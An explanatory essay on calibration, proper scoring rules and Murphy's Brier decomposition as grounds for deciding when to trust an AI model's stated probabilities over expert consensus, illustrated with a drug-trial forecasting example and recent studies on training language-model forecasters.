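# Scoring rules and conditional calibration as grounds for trusting AI judgment

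## Stated probabilities, track records and the question of deference

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability once the outcome is known. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gets a better grade if it rains than if it stays dry, and the grades over hundreds of days form a track record. Calibration is a related check on the same record, which tests whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast. Researchers developed these tools for human forecasters, but they also work for an AI model that attaches probabilities to its answers. People might therefore use them to decide when to trust a model over specialists.

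Suppose a company is about to report the result of a late-stage drug trial. Specialists who have followed the drug put its chance of success at 20%, while an AI model puts it at 80%. The model has an excellent overall record on several thousand earlier claims. A hospital planner with no view of her own needs a number to plan with. The model's record matters, since she would ignore a model with a poor one. But it is a record of other claims, and the model and the specialists may well have agreed on most of them. She needs to know which part of the record, if any, bears on this claim.

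### What calibration measures

A stated probability is a number from 0 to 1 that a forecaster attaches to a claim before learning whether it is true. The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so a single outcome can rarely show whether a stated probability such as 0.8 was good or bad. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the experiments up to that date, notes that if a person gives 0.7 to a proposition that turns out false, that alone does not invalidate the 0.7, but if a person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out true, something is wrong.

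A forecaster is calibrated if, among the claims it gives probability *p*, a share *p* turn out true. If a model gives ten claims a probability of 80% each and eight come true, it is calibrated on those ten. If only six come true, it is overconfident on them, and if all ten do, it is underconfident. But ten claims are far too few to judge whether the model is calibrated in general. Even when the claims are independent and each has a true chance of 80%, exactly eight come true only about 30% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time.

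*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which the stated probabilities for any given set of claims should add up to the number that come true. Eight should come true among ten claims at 80%, and also among five at 90% together with five at 70%. Calibration in this sense concerns how many claims come true, not which ones, so a forecaster can pass easily without knowing much. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day passes. So does the forecaster imagined in *On Individual Risk* (2014), who has a crystal ball, gives only 0% or 100%, and is always right. That paper treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check" that discredits a forecaster who fails it but proves little about one who passes. The formal scores discussed next do distinguish between the two forecasters.

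Höltgen argues that past calibration can support trust in future claims, under certain conditions. Suppose a large population of predictions has an average error of 0.2, meaning that the stated probabilities are 20 percentage points too high or too low overall. At most about 10% of the possible samples of 200 predictions would show an error below 0.05, and at most about 0.4% of samples of 500 would. A long record is therefore unlikely to make a bad forecaster look good by chance. But this argument holds only if the record and the new claims are drawn without bias from the same population, and the planner has reason to doubt that they are. Her claim stands out because the specialists reject it, so it is not a random draw, and the model may well be wrong more often about claims that specialists reject.

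Any claim also belongs to several sets. Höltgen discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave Angelina Jolie, a figure that presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who had grouped her differently might have given her a different number. Likewise, the claim about the drug trial belongs with all the claims the model has put at 80%, with all claims about drug trials, and with the claims that the model put at 80% and specialists put at 20%. The model's record can be good on the first set and very poor on the last.

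Recent theory builds this dependence into the definition of calibration. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) start from the fact that people observe outcomes but never probabilities. They interpret calibration error as how well some class of tests could distinguish the world described by the forecasts from the real one. A larger class of tests can expose more differences. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) concludes that the claim "the model is calibrated" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies which class of checks it covers and under what conditions.

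### Confidence in an answer and the probability of a claim

A track record can contain either of two kinds of probability, which are easy to confuse. One is confidence, the probability a person gives that their chosen answer is correct. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report on human confidence judgements, opens with a typical test question: which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and how probable is it that your answer is correct? With two options, confidence should not fall below 50%, because anyone below 50% should switch answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues call this way of asking the half-range method. In the full-range method, the experimenter fixes the claim beforehand ("the Suez Canal is longer") and the person gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is true.

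For a yes/no claim, an answer of "true" with confidence *c* means the claim has probability *c* of being true, and an answer of "false" with confidence *c* means it has probability 1 − *c*. To convert a probability *p* back, the answer is "true" when *p* exceeds 0.5, and the confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. So the specialists who give the drug trial a 20% chance of success are 80% confident that it will fail, while the model is 80% confident that it will succeed. A table that listed only confidences would show 80% for both, even though their probabilities of success differ by 60 points.

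The conversion assumes that the forecaster's probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to 1. It also fails when there are more than two options. A 40% confidence in one of four answers leaves 60% for the other three, but doesn't determine how to divide it among them.

The choice between confidence in an answer and probability of truth also affects what a calibration check can detect. Suppose a model answers "true" to 100 claims and "false" to another 100, always with 80% confidence, and gets 90 of the first group and 70 of the second right. It is right on 160 of 200 claims, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But when its answers are converted into probabilities of truth, 90% of the claims it put at 80% were true, as were 30% of the claims it put at 20%. The model understated the chance of truth in both groups. Checking only its overall confidence misses this because it was underconfident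 in its "true" answers and overconfident in its "false" answers by the same amount.

### Deference and disagreement

Deference means adopting another party's probability, or the decision it implies, in place of one's own. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, writes the strongest form as C(*p* | A(*p*) = *a*) = *a*, for every value of *a*. This means that a novice who learns that the expert gives the claim probability *a* gives it probability *a* too. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, define deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions rather than one's own. They add that deference can be local, as when a sensible person defers to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

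A person can use a forecast to make a decision without accepting its exact probability. In Höltgen's example, getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, so the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Someone with those preferences would take it whether the forecast was 40% or 90%. Similarly, the planner has to choose between the model and the specialists only if her own threshold lies between 20% and 80%.

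The expert consensus is the answer or probability that the relevant experts jointly support, here the 20%. In forecasting, the median of a crowd's estimates or the price in a betting market often serves as a proxy. A consensus deserves the same scrutiny as a model. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, but that in most other tasks people overestimated how much they knew.

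The disagreement set consists of the claims on which the model and experts favour different answers, or on which their probabilities differ by more than a stated gap. These tests can select different claims. If the experts give a claim 45% and the model gives it 55%, they favour different answers but are only ten points apart, whereas if the experts give it 55% and the model 95%, they favour the same answer despite a 40-point gap. Either test will do if the analyst fixes it before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, the analyst could define the set to include mostly claims the model got right.

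The usual argument for deferring to a machine is based on its track record. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces it to work on human authority by the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. On this argument, if an authority reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by replacing your own reasons with its verdict, and mixing your reasons back in only lowers your accuracy. Lange rejects this for AI. He thinks a model's output should count as one reason among others, and that the user should withhold or revisit deference in certain conditions, one of which is that a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees. The drug trial may well meet that condition. Under Lange's rule, the planner should stop and think, which is sound advice but doesn't give her a number. The track-record argument doesn't give her one either, because it only compares the model with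 her, and she already knows that the model is more reliable. She still needs a comparison between the model and the specialists on claims like this one.

### Calibrated for whom?

An older idea of calibration fits her problem better. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1982 under the name "probability calibration". A forecaster is calibrated in Lindley's sense if the decision maker would adopt the forecaster's probability as her own. This sense relates the forecaster to a particular user, whereas the frequency sense relates the forecaster to a set of outcomes, so the same forecaster can be calibrated for one person and not for another. French's *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986), on how to use a single expert's opinion, even suggested that calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker.

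Forecasts can be useful even when their probabilities are wrong in a known way. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) mentions a common suggestion for a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on days when it rains only 20% of the time, which is to read every 30% as 20%. Someone who knows the record can use the forecasts this way, but wouldn't adopt them as stated.

A user who knows something more may also have reason not to adopt a model's probabilities, even when they match the frequencies perfectly. In the earlier example, eight of the ten claims given 80% came true, so the model is calibrated on them. Suppose the specialists agreed with the model on exactly those eight and dissented on the two that failed. Someone who sees only the model's number does well to adopt 80%, but someone who also sees the specialists' view should not adopt it when they dissent. Two failures prove nothing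 by themselves; the example shows only that the overall figure is compatible with this pattern. The extra information need not come from experts. *Local Trust*, an online essay on deference, describes a doctor who gives a treatment a 70% chance of working and a patient who improves on that estimate by adding knowledge of her own medical history.

Valsecchi describes a Bayesian way to decide how far the planner should move, which treats the forecaster's number as data, like the result of an experiment. The user estimates how many times more likely that number would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiplies her prior odds by that ratio. If the planner has already adopted the specialists' 20%, her prior odds are 1 to 4. To reach the model's 80%, she needs odds of 4 to 1, which are sixteen times higher. She must therefore believe that, among claims the specialists put at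 20%, the model is sixteen times as likely to give 80% to a true claim as to a false one.

A good overall calibration record supports much less than that. Suppose half of all the claims in the record were true, as were 80% of those the model put at 80%. Then a true claim was four times as likely as a false one to be put at 80%. If the same ratio holds among claims the specialists doubt, the planner ends up at 50%, midway between the specialists and the model. If the model is equally likely to put true and false claims at 80% there, she stays at 20%.

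She would be right to go all the way to 80% if the model had the specialists' evidence, weighed it properly, and also knew something they didn't. Weatherson (2021) argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that the right response to two trusted experts depends on how the experts are related, which can't be worked out from their two probabilities alone.

### Why splitting the difference fails as a policy

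Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proved that you cannot consistently plan to trust the model when you have only its judgment, trust the specialists when you have only theirs, and average the two when they conflict, unless you are certain that they never will. His example has two weather forecasters, with forecasts A and B. Suppose you would adopt either forecast on its own, and would take a fixed weighted average of the two if they differed. Then, given A, you must expect B to equal A on average, and the other way round. This implies that the expected value of (A − B)² is zero, so you must be certain that the forecasters will never disagree.

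Dropping the fixed weights does not help much. Weatherson reports a result by Snow Zhang that rules out landing anywhere strictly between the two forecasts if each forecaster can issue only finitely many different numbers. Weatherson shows that landing between them becomes possible with infinitely many. Forecasts in whole percentages take at most 101 values, so Zhang's result applies in most practical cases.

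According to Gallow, the planner can resolve this either by ranking one party above the other or by no longer treating either one's number as final on its own. Both options require her to know something about what happens when the two parties disagree.

### A record borrowed from the consensus

A model can earn excellent grades without supplying any of that knowledge. Valsecchi mentions the "ultimate yes-man", an expert who only repeats the decision maker's own opinions to her and may still change her mind by doing so. A model could similarly repeat the specialists' probabilities on 95 of every 100 claims and depart from them on the other five. Its grades on the 95 would be the same as the specialists', regardless of what it could have worked out on its own. If the specialists are good, the model's overall record will be good too, because five bad departures in a hundred will barely lower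 it.

A model that faithfully copies the specialists' probabilities is very useful to someone who cannot consult them. The planner can consult them, and the 95 claims on which the model and the specialists gave the same probability cannot show her which is more accurate. The model's own judgement shows only where it disagrees with the specialists, so those claims need a separate test, including a check of whether the model is calibrated on them.

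## The Brier and log scores

Calibration cannot tell the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day from the one with a crystal ball, so a useful track record also needs a grade for each claim. Two grades are by far the most common. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y* (1 or 0):

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

The log score is the negative natural logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to what happened:

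Log score = −ln *p* if the claim is true, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is false

Lower is better on both scores, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all claims. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21 on the Brier score and 0.61 on the log score. A forecaster who says 100% on every rainy day and 0% on every dry day gets 0 on both. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 and 0.69, whatever happens.

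### Why honest reporting earns the best grade

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace both scores to the early 1950s. Glenn Brier wanted a grade that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and in 1956 John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the property Brier wanted. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Suppose S(*p*, *q*) is the score that a forecaster who believes *q* expects from stating *p*, where lower scores are better. The rule is proper if S(*q*, *q*) ≤ S(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*, and strictly proper if equality holds only when *p* = *q*.

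The Brier score passes in one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes *q* expects the claim to be true with probability *q* and false with probability 1 − *q*, so

S(*p*, *q*) = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the squared term is zero only when *p* = *q*. The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which falls as *p* rises towards *q* and increases once *p* exceeds *q*.

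*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), an introduction to fast decision models, uses the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely. Honestly reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. Reporting 90% or 50% worsens it to 0.25, because both are 20 points off. The expected log score is 0.61 for reporting 70%, 0.69 for hedging at 50% and 0.76 for exaggerating to 90%, so the log score penalizes exaggeration more than hedging.

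Simpler grades don't reward honesty in this way. If the grade were the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, the same forecaster would expect a difference of 0.42 after stating 70% and 0.30 after stating 100%, and so would do better to claim certainty. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, gives the same credit for a correct answer stated with 51% confidence as for one stated with 99%.

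Even a proper score stops rewarding honesty if the prize depends on rank. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the football prediction tournaments that the mathematics department at York has run for many years. If only the winner gets a prize, players in second or third place near the end have reason to state bolder probabilities than they believe. But MacKay, who was leading the first tournament with a few games left, submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones. A leaderboard that rewards only the top AI model gives developers similar reasons to misstate probabilities.

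### When the two scores pick different winners

Propriety determines what a forecaster should report, but not which of two flawed forecasters is better. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 97 right. The bold model states 99.9% confidence every time, and the cautious model states 90%.

| Model | Brier score, right answer | Brier score, wrong answer | Brier average | Log score, right answer | Log score, wrong answer | Log average |
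|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (99.9%) | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.208 |
| Cautious (90%) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.034 | 0.105 | 2.30 | 0.171 |

The bold model has the better Brier score and the cautious model has the better log score. Neither is calibrated, since a model that stated 97% throughout would have beaten both, with a Brier score of 0.029 and a log score of 0.135. The bold model's confidence is 2.9 percentage points too high and the cautious model's is 7 points too low. The Brier score penalizes only the size of that gap, so it favors the bold model. The log score penalizes the bold model heavily because a confidence of 99.9% implies one error in a thousand, and the model made errors at thirty times that rate.

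If each model had made two errors instead of three, the log ranking would have reversed and the bold model would have won on both scores. With six errors each, the cautious model would have won on both.

More data would make the averages more certain but would not remove the conflict. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many outcomes. In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du (2020) gives an example with a quantity that follows a standard bell curve. One forecast is too wide by some factor, and its rival is too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast does better on the log score, the narrow one does better on a score popular in meteorology, and they tie on the spherical score, which is also proper.

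Du recommends always reporting the log score, because it depends only on the probability given to what happened. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. In MacKay's imaginary match, Brazil beats Ghana, and a forecaster who gave Brazil 55% gets a worse Brier score than one who gave it 50%, because they divided the rest differently between a draw and a loss. The objection doesn't apply to yes/no claims, where the probability of one outcome fixes the other.

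The choice of score matters a great deal for a model that contradicts experts with near certainty. Suppose the bold model's three errors were the only claims on which it contradicted the experts. If it had stated 90% on those three, its Brier score would have improved only from 0.030 to 0.024, but its log score would have improved from 0.208 to 0.070. The Brier penalty for a single claim is at most 1, so in a record of 1,000 claims one confident error adds at most 0.001 to the average. The log penalty has no upper limit. It is 13.8 for a wrong claim at 99.9999% and infinite for one at 100%. A model can therefore have a good average Brier score despite a handful of wildly overconfident dissents, while a good log score makes such dissents less likely. But the log score penalizes an overconfident error equally when the experts agreed with the model, so it does not specifically test the dissents.

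A single infinite score would make any average infinite, so analysts often impose a limit, which can remove the incentive for honesty. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training AI forecasters, proves this for a log score that treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Someone who believes a claim is 99.95% likely then expects a penalty of 0.0040 for saying so and 0.0035 for claiming certainty, because the limit caps the penalty for being wrong, while a correct claim of certainty still incurs none. Restricting the forecast itself to between 0.1% and 99.9% avoids this problem, but forecasts of 99.9% and 100% then receive the same score.

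### A score as an average over decisions

Mark Schervish's 1989 work explains why the two scores differ. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) credit Shuford and others (1966) with the formula behind his explanation, and Schervish with seeing what it meant for decisions.

The explanation starts from a decision threshold, like the 25% chance of rain that justified taking an umbrella. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, describe a system that either sends an answer for human review or releases it. If review costs a fraction *c* of the loss that a released fault would cause, review pays exactly when the probability of a fault exceeds *c*. Compared with someone who knew the truth, the system loses *c* when it reviews a sound answer and 1 − *c* when it releases a faulty one. *Evaluating and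 Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes this loss for any claim and threshold as follows:

- *c*, if the claim is false and *p* is at or above *c*
- 1 − *c*, if the claim is true and *p* is below *c*
- 0 otherwise

Schervish showed that every proper score is a weighted total of these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes, this assumes that the user sets the threshold to suit the costs. Proper scores differ only in the weights. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2, and the log score gives threshold *c* the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit towards 0 and 1. A true claim makes this easy to check. The user loses 1 − *c* at every threshold above *p*, and the integral of 2(1 − *c*) from *p* to 1 is (1 − *p*)², the Brier score. With the log weights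 the integrand becomes 1/*c*, and the integral is −ln *p*. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, which affects no ranking.)

The Brier score gives thresholds from 50% to 90% more than four times as much weight as those from 90% to 99%. The log score gives thresholds from 90% to 99% slightly more weight than those from 50% to 90%, and it gives those from 99% to 99.9% almost as much weight as those from 90% to 99%.

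The Brier score favors the bold model and the log score favors the cautious one because they weight thresholds differently. The two models lead to different actions only at thresholds between 90% and 99.9%, where a user of the bold model acts on all 100 answers and a user of the cautious model acts on none. At a threshold of *c*, acting on all of them loses 3*c* in total and acting on none loses 97(1 − *c*), so the bold model is the better guide up to a threshold of 97% and the cautious model is better above it. The Brier score weights thresholds evenly, so the longer range from 90% to 97% outweighs the range above it. The log score gives thresholds near 100% enough extra weight to reverse that result.

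Choosing a score therefore means judging which mistakes matter. Suppose that wrongly overriding the specialists would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly following them. The hospital planner should override them only at a probability of 99% or more, and the cautious model would serve her better despite its worse Brier score. If the two mistakes were equally bad, her threshold would be 50% and the models would be equally useful to her.

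An analyst who knows roughly which thresholds matter can average over only those. Critics in medicine had objected that the Brier score includes thresholds no clinician would use, and Flores and colleagues respond with versions that cover only a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. Few researchers seem to consider which thresholds to include. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, with help from a language model, and found that proper scores were rare. Accuracy, the most common measure at two of the three conferences, uses a single threshold of 50%.

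Analysts can also change the weights. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the beta family of scores, which weights each threshold *c* in proportion to *c*^(α−1) × (1 − *c*)^(β−1). Setting both α and β to 1 gives the Brier score. Making α small relative to β moves weight to low thresholds, which increases the penalty when an AI agent predicts success on a task and then fails it.

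The log score can also be interpreted in terms of money, as Tammet and colleagues explain. If a gambler bets all their wealth on each answer at even odds, dividing it between "true" and "false" in proportion to the stated probabilities, the average log score determines how fast the wealth grows. After the 100 answers, a gambler who followed the bold model would have about a fortieth as much money as one who followed the cautious model.

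### From expected accuracy to deference

Dorst and colleagues link their decision-based notion of deference to scores by a theorem. Its simplest version, which they take from work by Levinstein in 2019, concerns a single yes/no claim. The user has fixed probabilities over a finite set of possibilities, and need not know what probability the source will give. The user "simply trusts" the source about the claim if two conditions hold for every number *t*:

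- on learning only that the source's probability is at least *t*, the user's own would be at least *t*
- on learning only that it is at most *t*, the user's own would be at most *t*

According to the theorem, the user simply trusts the source about the claim if and only if the user expects the source's probability to do at least as well as their own current probability on every continuous, truth-directed, strictly proper score. The two expected scores are equal only if the user is certain that the source's probability is the same as their own. A score is truth-directed if moving a probability closer to the truth always improves the score.

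Dorst and colleagues extend this from claims to numerical quantities, such as inches of rain or the payoff of a bet. They prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- For every quantity and every *t*, learning that the source's estimate is at least *t* would put the user's estimate at *t* or above.
- For every quantity, the user expects the source's estimate to be at least as accurate as their own on every measure that rewards honest estimates and varies smoothly enough (the technical condition is absolute continuity), with equality only if the user is certain that the two estimates coincide.
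- In every decision with finitely many options, the user expects to do at least as well by following the source's recommendation as by picking any one option without it.

*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof of the link between trust and accuracy.

The requirement covers every such score because expecting the source to do better on one is not enough. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, a user gives a claim a probability of 40% and expects the source to state either 90% or 40%, with equal chances. The user would move to 80% on hearing 90%, and to 0% on hearing 40%. They expect a better Brier score from the source than from their own 40%, 0.165 against 0.24. Yet a user who should act only at 85% or above should not hand over the decision, because the source's 90% would trigger an action that a probability of 80% does not justify. The theorem needs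 all the scores because, by Schervish's result, the weight can be put on any threshold by choosing the right score. The user must therefore expect the source to do at least as well as they would at every threshold.

The theorem also concerns what the user expects before hearing the source's number. *Local Trust* stresses this timing with the example of a weather forecaster, Alice. The user does well to let Alice decide about a bet on rain, but after hearing her say 75%, the user moves only to 70%. Under a proper score, a user who has settled on a probability expects any other fixed number to score worse. A planner who still believes 20% after hearing the model's 80% expects a Brier score of 0.16 from her own number and 0.52 from the model's.

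Learning that specialists disagree with the model can overturn the planner's earlier expectation that it will outscore her. Suppose she starts at 50% on every claim, and the model states 80% or 20% equally often. She believes that 80% of the claims it puts at 80% are true, and 20% of those it puts at 20%. She simply trusts it, and so expects it to beat her on every proper score. On the Brier score, she expects 0.16 for the model and 0.25 for herself. She also believes that the specialists dissent from one in ten of its forecasts, and that the answer it rates more likely is right 85% of the time when they concur and 35% of the time when they dissent. Her beliefs are consistent, because these rates average out to 80% across all forecasts. But when she learns that the specialists dissent from a forecast, she expects the model to score 0.43 on it, worse than the 0.25 she would get by staying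 at 50%.

The theorem still holds after this news, but it now applies to her updated beliefs, which no longer meet the condition for trust. An analyst can compare the model with the specialists on contested claims by subtracting the model's score from theirs.

### The scores as training rewards

Developers also use proper scores to train forecasting models. In theory, all strictly proper scores reward the same honest report, but a training run is finite, and the scores differ in how strongly they separate one forecast from another. If an event happens, the difference in log score between forecasts of 5% and 1% is about nine times the difference between forecasts of 60% and 50%. On the Brier score, the first difference is slightly smaller than the second.

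In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B on yes/no questions about news events, varying only the score used as the reward. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for the final test. The model produced eight forecasts for each training question, and the training made forecasts that scored above the group's average more likely. Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose proprietary software built the question set. The other two, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, are academics.

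Besides the Brier, log and spherical scores, the paper uses two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight on thresholds near 50%. The table's last column shows the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies across ten groups of forecasts.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
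| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 |

For comparison, giving every test question 27%, the share of training questions that resolved "yes", would have produced a Brier score of about 0.204. Training with any of the five rewards improved on the original model. The differences among the rewards are much less certain, because each row comes from a single training run.

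When the team repeated the Brier and log runs with three seeds each, the order on the Brier score reversed, with an average of 0.1662 for the Brier-trained models and 0.1651 for the log-trained ones. Single Brier-trained runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the seed affected the score more than the choice between these two rewards did. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, with a calibration error of 0.043 compared with 0.066 for the Brier-trained ones, although the worst log-trained run was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained run.

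Turtel and colleagues also asked where the improvement came from, using a method that Satopää, Tetlock and others published in 2021. It attributes differences in the Brier score to bias (a general tendency to state probabilities too high or too low), information (variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes) and noise (variation that does not). These three components are inferred from a statistical model, whereas the older split of the Brier score into calibration and resolution is calculated directly from the forecasts and outcomes.

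In the original runs, both models improved on the untrained model's Brier score by an estimated 10% or so, but the sources of the gain differed. For the log-trained model, 6.1 percentage points came from less bias, 2.6 from less noise and 1.3 from more information. For the Brier-trained model, the figures were 5.8, 0.4 and 3.7. In the repeat runs too, the Brier-trained models had more information and the log-trained models had less bias and noise. The reward may not be the only cause of the difference. In the original runs, the Brier-trained model also wrote more than twice as much text per forecast as the log-trained model, and the longer reasoning may have helped it.

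Of these three sources of improvement, information matters most to someone deciding whether to believe a model over experts. A model can improve its average score by becoming less erratic, without gaining any information that the experts lack. Extra information could justify a model's disagreement with experts, but only if the experts don't have it, and Turtel and colleagues did not compare their models with experts.

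## Calibration and resolution as parts of a score

Two forecasters can earn the same Brier score for different reasons. Suppose one gives 60% to every true claim and 40% to every false one. Another gives each claim either 80% or 20%, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second turn out to be true. Both score 0.16. The 60/40 forecaster separates true claims from false ones perfectly but is badly underconfident, while the 80/20 forecaster is calibrated but separates them less well. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that distinguish these two cases.

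### Murphy's three parts

Sort the claims into groups that received the same stated probability. Group *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *N* claims, its stated probability is *p*ₖ, and a share *f*ₖ of its claims are true. Within the group, true claims cost (1 − *p*ₖ)² each and false ones cost *p*ₖ². The algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper then gives the group's average score:

(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² + *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ)

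The squared gap is the added penalty for stating *p*ₖ when the frequency was *f*ₖ. The other term is the penalty the forecaster would still have received after stating *f*ₖ. Averaged over all claims, the squared gap is the calibration error and the other term is the refinement error. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), Sanders split the score this way in 1963.

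Murphy's version compares the remainder with the score of someone who knows only the overall share of true claims, *b*, and states it every time. That person scores *b*(1 − *b*), the variance of the outcomes. Total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them, so the refinement error is *b*(1 − *b*) minus the average of (*f*ₖ − *b*)². Putting the pieces together:

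Brier score = Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² − Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

When claims are grouped by stated probability, the Brier score has three parts: calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and the frequency of true claims in that group. Resolution is the average squared distance between the groups' frequencies and the overall frequency, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the claims.

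Suppose three models each judge the same 100 claims, half of them true. The calibrated and overconfident models each put 50 claims in their high group and 50 in their low group.

| Model | Stated probabilities | Share true | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 80% or 20% | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
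| Overconfident | 90% or 10% | 80% or 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The overconfident model is far more useful than the constant one, even though it fails a calibration check that the constant model passes. It favors the right answer on 80 claims out of 100, while the constant model never favors either answer. For the decisions discussed earlier, a user does better with the overconfident model at any threshold between 20% and 80%. Its exaggeration does harm only at thresholds from 10% to 20% and from 80% to 90%, where the user would do better with the constant 50%.

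Resolution depends only on how the stated probabilities group the claims, not on the probabilities themselves. A model that stated 20% wherever the calibrated model states 80%, and the reverse, would also have a resolution of 0.09, but its Brier score would be a very poor 0.52. Someone who knew its record could correct its forecasts by swapping the two numbers. Resolution therefore measures what a user could learn from the forecasts after correcting them.

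Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each part is also a difference between two scores. Calibration error is the forecaster's score minus the score after replacing every *p*ₖ with *f*ₖ. Resolution is the score of the constant forecast *b* minus that corrected score. The method also works for other scores. For the overconfident model's log score, it gives a calibration error of 0.044, a resolution of 0.193 and an uncertainty of 0.693, for a total score of 0.545.

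Siegert warns that the overall frequency is often too easy a benchmark to beat. He applied the same method to forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a related score for continuous quantities. Resolution fell by almost half, from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees, when he replaced the long-run record with a benchmark that accounted for the previous year's temperature. For someone deciding whether to defer to a model over experts, the natural benchmark is the experts' own probabilities.

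The uncertainty term needs care when the stated probability is confidence in an answer, because the term then depends on how often the forecaster is right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 language models and one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right and had a Brier score of 0.103, while the volunteer got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. But uncertainty works out at 0.143 for Gemini and 0.208 for the volunteer. Compared with stating their overall accuracy every time, the volunteer's varying confidence improved the score by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040, so Gemini did well mainly because it was right more often.

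### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model would have no calibration error if it attached its overall accuracy to every answer, but the model would have to know that accuracy. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration without even that knowledge, whatever the outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

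*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that many journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that seven years passed between the technical report and publication. Hart's own 1995 proof imagines a game between the forecaster and a rainmaker who controls the weather and wants to spoil the forecaster's record. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, he could work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to a fixed grid such as multiples of 10%. Over many days, the law of large numbers would keep the frequencies close to the forecasts. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use.

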